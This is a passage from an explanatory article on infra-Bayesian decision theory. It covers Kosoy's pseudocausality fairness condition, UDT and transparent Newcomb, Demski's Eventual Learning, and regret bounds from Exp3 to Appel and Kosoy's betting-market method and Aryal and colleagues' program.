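| The same with noise | "Two-box if full" | The agent one-boxes on an occasional full box | Yes |

### Whether the remaining problem is fair

UDT one-boxes in the full-box version, with or without noise, because it judges policies before any observation, and a policy of one-boxing on a full box is worth $1,000,000. A follower of causal decision theory who sees a full box takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory gives no answer without noise, because an agent that is certain to one-box can't calculate its expected payoff conditional on two-boxing.

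The 2020 post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presented an implementation of UDT as a natural consequence of the theory. Here the two approaches differ, and Kosoy leans towards thinking that UDT demands too much. She argues that without pseudocausality, we would be asking the agent to stick to the optimal policy even after an observation that its assumptions rule out. A learner can't do that, because when it observes something that a hypothesis rules out, it has to drop that hypothesis and act on the others it has.

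Kosoy therefore wants the test for a fair decision problem to include pseudocausality. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the need for such a test in his work on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Someone could easily design a problem that rewards an agent for always picking the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make the agent rational. Yudkowsky proposed that a fair problem depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Transparent Newcomb passes his test, but Kosoy would add pseudocausality because she thinks agents can't be expected to learn without it.

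This sacrifices some reflective consistency, the property of not wanting to replace one's own way of making decisions. An agent that expected to face the full-box problem would want to become one that reliably one-boxes. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, also sees a conflict between reflective consistency and Bayesian updating, and would give up the updating. Kosoy agrees that updating has to be partly abandoned, but in problems that aren't pseudocausal she would rather give up reflective consistency.

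Her argument separates learnable from unlearnable problems slightly differently than pseudocausality does. In the empty-box version, the best policy also depends on what the agent would do after seeing something it never sees, and the infra-Bayesian agent gets this right. In the full-box version, an agent that follows the best policy sees a full box every time, so nothing contradicts its assumptions, but the hypothesis gives it no reason to adopt that policy.

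The argument also fits poorly with her defence of the Nirvana trick. She had argued that an outside observer who counts the money must concede that the agent behaves rationally. In the full-box version, the same observer would see UDT agents leave with $1,000,000, while an infra-Bayesian agent might leave with $1,000.

One reader had already objected that the trick only returns what its designer puts in, and took the failure on transparent Newcomb as confirmation. When Kosoy explained why a learner has to discard contradicted hypotheses, the reader answered that learning agents should solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy replied that there is "probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there", but she did not state or prove one.

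Such a theorem would have to cover agents that learn from a broad range of hypotheses. It couldn't be about this problem alone, because a learner that tried each of the four policies for a while would discover that two of them earn a million every time, provided that Omega predicts the policy in use in each episode. Kosoy doesn't regard blind trial and error over whole policies as a real solution, though, since it makes no use of regularities in the world.

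Another critic suggested that infra-Bayesianism deals with the statistics of an environment, whereas FDT is concerned with which logical facts make a program succeed. On this view, progress on transparent Newcomb would require a suitable account of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about mathematical facts the agent hasn't worked out. Kosoy disagreed that the theory ignores structure, because its hypotheses reflect how each problem is built and an agent should be able to use this to learn faster. But she saw some truth in the criticism, because she thought an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn and can't just be a system of logical relationships supplied from outside.

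### Beliefs about one's own program

Kosoy later corrected part of her argument, because a different version of her theory does one-box in the full-box problem. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposed agents whose hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and determines which computations the physical universe is running. The agent can use this to locate itself in the universe, instead of assuming a fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings.

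Kosoy's spouse, Marcus, pointed out that pseudocausality isn't quite the right fairness condition for these agents. Kosoy agreed, and said that a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box problem, even without noise. This weakens her defence of pseudocausality as a limit on what agents can achieve, because the limit depends on the kind of hypotheses the agent uses.

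Physicalist agents still don't always agree with UDT. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent sees a green or red light, presses button A or button B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. But the light is always red. A UDT agent plans to one-box after green and two-box after red, so it collects $1,001,000. A physicalist agent might two-box in both cases and get $1,000. If it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that all its assumptions about the world needed revising, so it would have no reason to keep to a plan of one-boxing after green.

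This example fits Kosoy's original argument better than transparent Newcomb does, because here the best policy does depend on a promise about an observation that the rules exclude. She has mentioned variants of infra-Bayesianism with built-in noise or infinitesimal probabilities, which have weaker fairness conditions than pseudocausality. She concedes that these variants might be contrived. For physicalism, she has drafted a definition of learning but left open exactly when a learning agent would behave as FDT recommends.

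### Paying for the same coin forever

UDT has its own difficulty with learning, which decision theory researcher Abram Demski described in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024). People who apply UDT to a problem usually assume that the agent's prior matches the problem's description. A realistic agent would have to start with a broad prior and learn which problem it faces, but a broad prior contains many strange possibilities, and UDT never stops taking them into account.

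Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy ignores what might have happened in other worlds. If the reward were large enough, an agent on Earth with this prior would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, no matter how much evidence it had that it was on Earth and that there were no lizards.

Demski also considers a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 every week, always based on the same coin flip. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would have handed over the $100. UDT recommends paying forever. Demski expects many people to feel by the hundredth week that they are giving up money for a world that never existed, perhaps more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

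This case satisfies pseudocausality when treated as one long episode, because a refusal would be visible whenever Omega asked. But the agent gets no new episodes with new coin flips, in which a policy of paying would sometimes win the prize.

Demski's proposed condition, Eventual Learning, lets an agent follow UDT with a prior that gradually incorporates its past observations. The agent may remain updateless about recent events, but every fact eventually becomes part of the prior. It would stop paying for the single coin, but might still learn to pay when each mugging uses a new one. Demski doesn't firmly endorse this condition as a standard of rationality. A defender of UDT could object that an agent that updates would want to modify itself to stop updating. Demski replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents would keep their own decision rule, and that an agent with a broad prior might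 well change it.

Kosoy responded in a comment of December 12, 2025, listed on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page of research notes. She agreed that a perfectly updateless agent cannot learn. She thinks an agent should be updateless about physics but should learn about logic, which suggests that it should keep paying if Omega reuses a physical coin. In her earlier notes on physicalist agents, she wrote that these agents would refuse to pay if Omega kept reusing the same mathematical fact, but would pay if it used a new one each time. She believes that her no-regret condition for these agents implies something like Eventual Learning, but has left the proof for future work.

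## 2021 to 2026: what has been proved about optimality and regret

A 2025 theorem shows that in pseudocausal problems, if the agent is patient enough, the best policy under the supra-POMDP does about as well against the real Omega as any policy can, even though the supra-POMDP lets Murphy guess falsely. The theorem assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis. Agents that must learn it need separate results, and the main regret bounds from 2021 to 2025 are for simpler settings.

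### The right policy in the long run

The theorem measures patience by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each episode counts γ times as much as the one before it, so the total loss is

(1 − γ) × (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …),

where L₀ is the loss in the first episode, L₁ the loss in the second, and so on. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9999, the agent in effect looks about 10,000 episodes ahead.

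Let L* be the lowest expected loss per episode that any policy achieves against the real Omega, and let V(γ) be the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves under the supra-POMDP. If the problem is pseudocausal, V(γ) tends to L* as γ tends to 1. If the worst-case loss of the agent's policy also approaches V(γ) in this limit, the policy's true loss tends to L*.

One half of the proof shows that V(γ) is at least L*. Murphy can always guess truthfully, and the agent's loss is then the same as it would be against Omega, so every policy's worst-case loss is at least its true loss.

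For the other half, suppose the agent follows π*, the optimal policy from the definition of pseudocausality, in every episode. Call a guess harmful if it raises the agent's expected loss in that episode above L*. If a harmful guess left all the probability in place, the guessed policy would never visibly depart from π*. By pseudocausality, the guessed policy would then be optimal too, and the agent's loss would be L*, so the guess wouldn't be harmful. Every harmful guess therefore removes some probability. An episode has only finitely many policies to guess, so there is a number α below 1 such that every harmful guess leaves at most a share α of the probability.

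If Murphy makes m harmful guesses, two limits apply to the total loss:

- At most α^m of the probability survives, so the total loss is at most α^m.
- Only m episodes go worse than L*. Even if these are the first m episodes, which count most, and each brings the maximum loss of 1, the total is at most 1 − γ^m + γ^m L*.

The first limit is close to 0 when m is large, and the second is close to L* when m is small and γ is close to 1. Murphy can't avoid both limits, so V(γ) tends to L*. The statement about the agent's policy follows because the policy's true loss never exceeds its worst-case loss.

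In a single episode of counterfactual mugging with a 1% chance of heads, a false guess of "refuse" raises the loss of always paying from 0.01 to about 0.98, but it leaves only 99% of the probability, so α = 0.99. Together, the two limits keep the worst-case loss of always paying below 0.041 at γ = 0.9999 and below 0.0105 at γ = 0.999999. Always refusing has a worst-case loss of 0.99 at any γ.

These figures measure how patient an agent must be before using the right hypothesis leads it to the right policy. They don't measure how long the agent needs to find that hypothesis among others, and the proof contains no algorithm for finding it. When Kosoy claimed that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward, she added that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a standard for algorithms to meet rather than an algorithm itself.

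### Learnability without a rate

Some results prove that an agent can learn a class of hypotheses but give no rate. The simplest is for bandits in which each arm has a credal set instead of a single distribution. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that an agent can learn any countable class of these bandits by playing the arm with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that some arm's expected loss is at most c. Whatever Murphy does, that arm's average loss can't stay above c in the long run. Murphy may keep another arm's losses low until the agent favours it, but the agent switches if that arm then starts to do worse than c, so he can't keep the agent's average loss above c.

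The same post reports a broader theorem by Kosoy about partially observed processes whose transitions are credal sets. An agent can learn a class of these processes if each has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other no matter what Murphy does.

The supra-POMDP for a Newcombian problem doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply. Its transitions are sets of contributions, because probability vanishes after a false guess. Its states also include Murphy's guess, which no policy can force. Every episode starts afresh, which might be enough for a similar proof.

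### Treating every policy as an arm

Kosoy points out that an easy way to get an algorithm with a regret bound is to treat each complete policy for an episode as one arm of a bandit and run Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits with adversarial rewards.

Exp3 gives every arm a weight and draws arms at random, with higher weights making an arm more likely. After each round, it lowers the weight of the arm it drew according to the loss it suffered. It first divides that loss by the probability of drawing the arm, which makes up for the arms it rarely tries. With N arms and T rounds, its expected total regret is at most

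√(2TN ln N).

This bound assumes that the loss each arm would bring in a given round doesn't depend on which arm the agent draws. A Newcombian problem satisfies this assumption if Omega sees which policy the agent draws and responds only to that policy. Omega would then fill the box in every episode where the agent drew one-boxing, however unlikely that draw was.

If Omega sees only the probabilities, the bound still holds, but achieving low regret leads to a low payoff. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues studied, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing whatever the box contains. Exp3's regret is measured against the best single arm, given the boxes that Omega actually filled, and two-boxing is always the best arm. Low regret therefore requires the agent to two-box almost every time and earn about 5 per episode instead of 10.

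Infra-Bayesian agents need a similar assumption about randomness. In a discussion under *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy considered letting the agent randomize in a way that Murphy could never observe. She noted that the theory could then no longer represent Newcombian problems, or would at least need a more complicated mechanism to represent some of them.

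When Omega does see the draw, the bound is easy to apply. With ten possible observations and two actions, and so 1,024 policies, an average regret of 0.1 per episode requires

T = 2 × 1,024 × ln 1,024 / 0.1² ≈ 1.4 million episodes.

Twenty observations would require about 2.9 billion episodes. For the four policies in transparent Newcomb, about 1,100 episodes are enough, even in the full-box version, which isn't pseudocausal.

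This is the blind trial and error that Kosoy thinks misses the point. Exp3 treats two policies as unrelated arms even if they differ in their response to only one of the ten observations, so it learns nothing about one from trying the other. An agent that could learn a rule such as "Omega pays those who would pay" could apply it to policies it had never tried.

### Rates for games and bandits

The first relevant bound came from a 2021 study of unknown Markov games by Tian and colleagues. In these games, two players with opposed interests move through a set of states, and the learner controls only one player. Their aim was not to develop infra-Bayesianism, but the opponent can play the role of Murphy. Appel and Kosoy explain that choosing a distribution from a set at every step, as Murphy does, is equivalent to being the second player in such a game.

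With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, Tian and colleagues' regret bound grows as H²(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They measured regret against the reward that the best policy can guarantee. They also showed that regret against the best policy in hindsight can be exponential in H.

In her 2024 thesis on imprecise bandits, Kosoy removed the states but allowed infinitely many arms. Each arm has a fixed, unknown credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, an adversary sees which arm the agent chose and picks a distribution from that arm's set.

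One of her examples is a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and both routes cross a third road. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema trips may change every day, even in response to the lights. The program's goal is to do as well as the best fixed setting of the lights would under the worst driver behaviour that fits these constraints.

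Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the set. Over N rounds, its regret grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. If the hypotheses are separated by a suitable gap, regret grows only as ln N.

The result depends on the strong assumption that linear equations for the expected outcome define the credal sets, as in the traffic example, where two expected totals are fixed. This excludes simple intervals, such as a chance of payment between 0.3 and 0.7, if the agent observes only whether it was paid. Inequalities make low regret harder to achieve. Kosoy proved that for one family of bandits with infinitely many arms, in which each hypothesis amounts to an inequality, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)),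 where D is the dimension of the space of arms. For D = 21, this is N^0.9.

### A general theory of robust regret

Appel and Kosoy developed a more general method in 2025, which divides the problem into estimating what will happen and deciding what to do.

The estimates come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever the forecast disagrees with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecast kept contradicting a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would eventually own more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. The forecast's error in each round is a squared distance between distributions. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error against a true one stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, no matter how many rounds the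 agent plays.

Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too high. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, and the arm actually pays 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. This forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor doesn't bet against it, and the agent keeps expecting too much. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

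The agent chooses actions by weighing immediate reward against information. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret the agent may have to accept on hypotheses that differ from its current forecast by no more than about ε. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, and estimation is easy, regret grows as √T. If it shrinks as √ε, the upper bound is T^(3/4) but the lower bound is only √T, so the theory doesn't give the exact rate. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any c < 1.

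Appel and Kosoy applied the method to both earlier settings. For Kosoy's bandits, the regret bound now has a factor of the number of unknown parameters instead of its square, so with ten parameters that factor falls from 100 to 10. For processes with states, they reduced the bound's growth from T^(2/3) to √T. Cutting the bound on average regret to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many episodes instead of 1,000 times as many.

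| Result | Setting | Growth of total regret | Does the agent see the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Markov games | H²(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Kosoy | Bandits with linear credal sets | √T, or ln T with a gap | There is no state |
| Appel and Kosoy | The same bandits | √T, with fewer factors for dimension | There is no state |
| Appel and Kosoy | Decision processes with credal-set transitions | H√(S³AT) | Yes |

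For processes with states, the improvement may take many episodes to appear. Tian and colleagues allowed larger total rewards, which accounts for one of their factors of H. If we correct for this and ignore constants and logarithms, the newer bound becomes smaller than theirs after about S⁷A episodes, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve √T regret for processes with states. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, a post about her thesis, Kosoy says the bandit version also lacks an efficient algorithm, probably because nobody has got around to finding one.

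None of the bounds in the table covers a supra-POMDP with hidden guesses. In the settings they cover, the agent either sees the state or there is no state, and the hypotheses use credal sets, so no probability mass can vanish. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy leaves open whether her bandit results extend beyond credal sets. She has said elsewhere that an algorithm with a good bound for supra-POMDPs very likely exists. But even ordinary POMDPs have received relatively little attention, because finding the best policy for them is computationally very hard.

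Appel and Kosoy's general framework might also yield a regret bound for Newcombian problems. It lets a whole policy count as one action, so a hypothesis could specify what happens under each policy, without any guess by Murphy. Unlike Exp3, the agent could then use what its hypotheses imply about how policies are related. As with Exp3, Omega would have to respond to the policy the agent actually drew. A useful bound would require calculating the decision-estimation coefficient for a class of Newcombian problems, and neither of Appel and Kosoy's two applications covers such a class.

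### How much low regret guarantees

David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* objects that even a proven regret bound may guarantee little. In one of its examples, the agent loses 1 if it takes action Y and nothing if it takes action X. It also loses 10 whenever it observes a 1 and nothing when it observes a 0. Its actions don't affect what it observes, so it should always choose X.

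One policy chooses Y for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to X after the first exception. If the observations alternate forever, the agent loses 1 more per round than it needs to, yet this policy has low infra-Bayesian regret on every bandit with credal sets. Murphy could exploit the flaw only if he had enough control to keep the observations alternating, which would make the agent lose 6 per round on average. With that much control, he would do better to show a 1 every time, which would make the agent lose 10 per round.

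A richer set of hypotheses removes some of these flaws. Suppose the sequence that triggers the policy's flaw instead has a 1 in every square-free position, meaning one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. About 61% of positions are square-free. Under the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, Murphy can show a 1 at most two-thirds of the time. If Murphy produces the square-free sequence instead, this reduces the agent's losses by only about 0.6 per round but tricks it into wasting 1 per round, so an agent with low regret on this hypothesis can't have the flaw. Matolcsi concludes that the theory improves on classical guarantees, but that its hypotheses may need to be very detailed before the guarantees mean much.

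He also describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses explain, its losses fall below what those hypotheses guarantee. The agent could then touch the stove and still satisfy the regret bound. By the same reasoning, an agent that had enough unexplained good luck could refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and still have low regret.

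Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove to explore, as any learner must, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned its hand many times, and that it was odd for nice weather to remove the guarantee. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule out this behavior, but argued that a natural algorithm would follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if doing so was optimal under one of those hypotheses.

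She also proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She withdrew it because several hypotheses can be true at once, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for all of them. She tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally. This defends the agent's behaviour but does not rebut Matolcsi's point about the bound.

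### A program that plays Newcomb's problem

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning program. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. Its run on Newcomb's problem tested only planning, since it started with the full reward table (10 or 0 for one-boxing, 11 or 1 for two-boxing) and the predictor's accuracy α. If the program one-boxes with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability

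q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α),

and the expected reward is 10q + 1 − p. At the threshold of α = 0.55, always one-boxing and always two-boxing both earn 5.5. At α = 0.9, they earn 9 and 2. The program compares a grid of values for p, and it picked the best one in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes. Since q is a known function of p, it had no need for Murphy to guess its policy.

The infra-Bayesian program does learn in another experiment, which involves no predictor. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The program learns which arm is which but plans for the worst case, in which the world is risky.

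When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian program that started out believing only 1% were had a median regret of 609.6. The infra-Bayesian program and a Bayesian with the correct prior both had a median of 9.6. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian program had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. An agent would accumulate a regret of 39.6 by choosing the worse arm of a safe world 99 times.

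Aryal and colleagues measured regret in this experiment against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, which is a stricter standard than infra-Bayesian regret. They describe their regret bounds as linear, so the bound on average regret per round does not shrink as the program plays more rounds.
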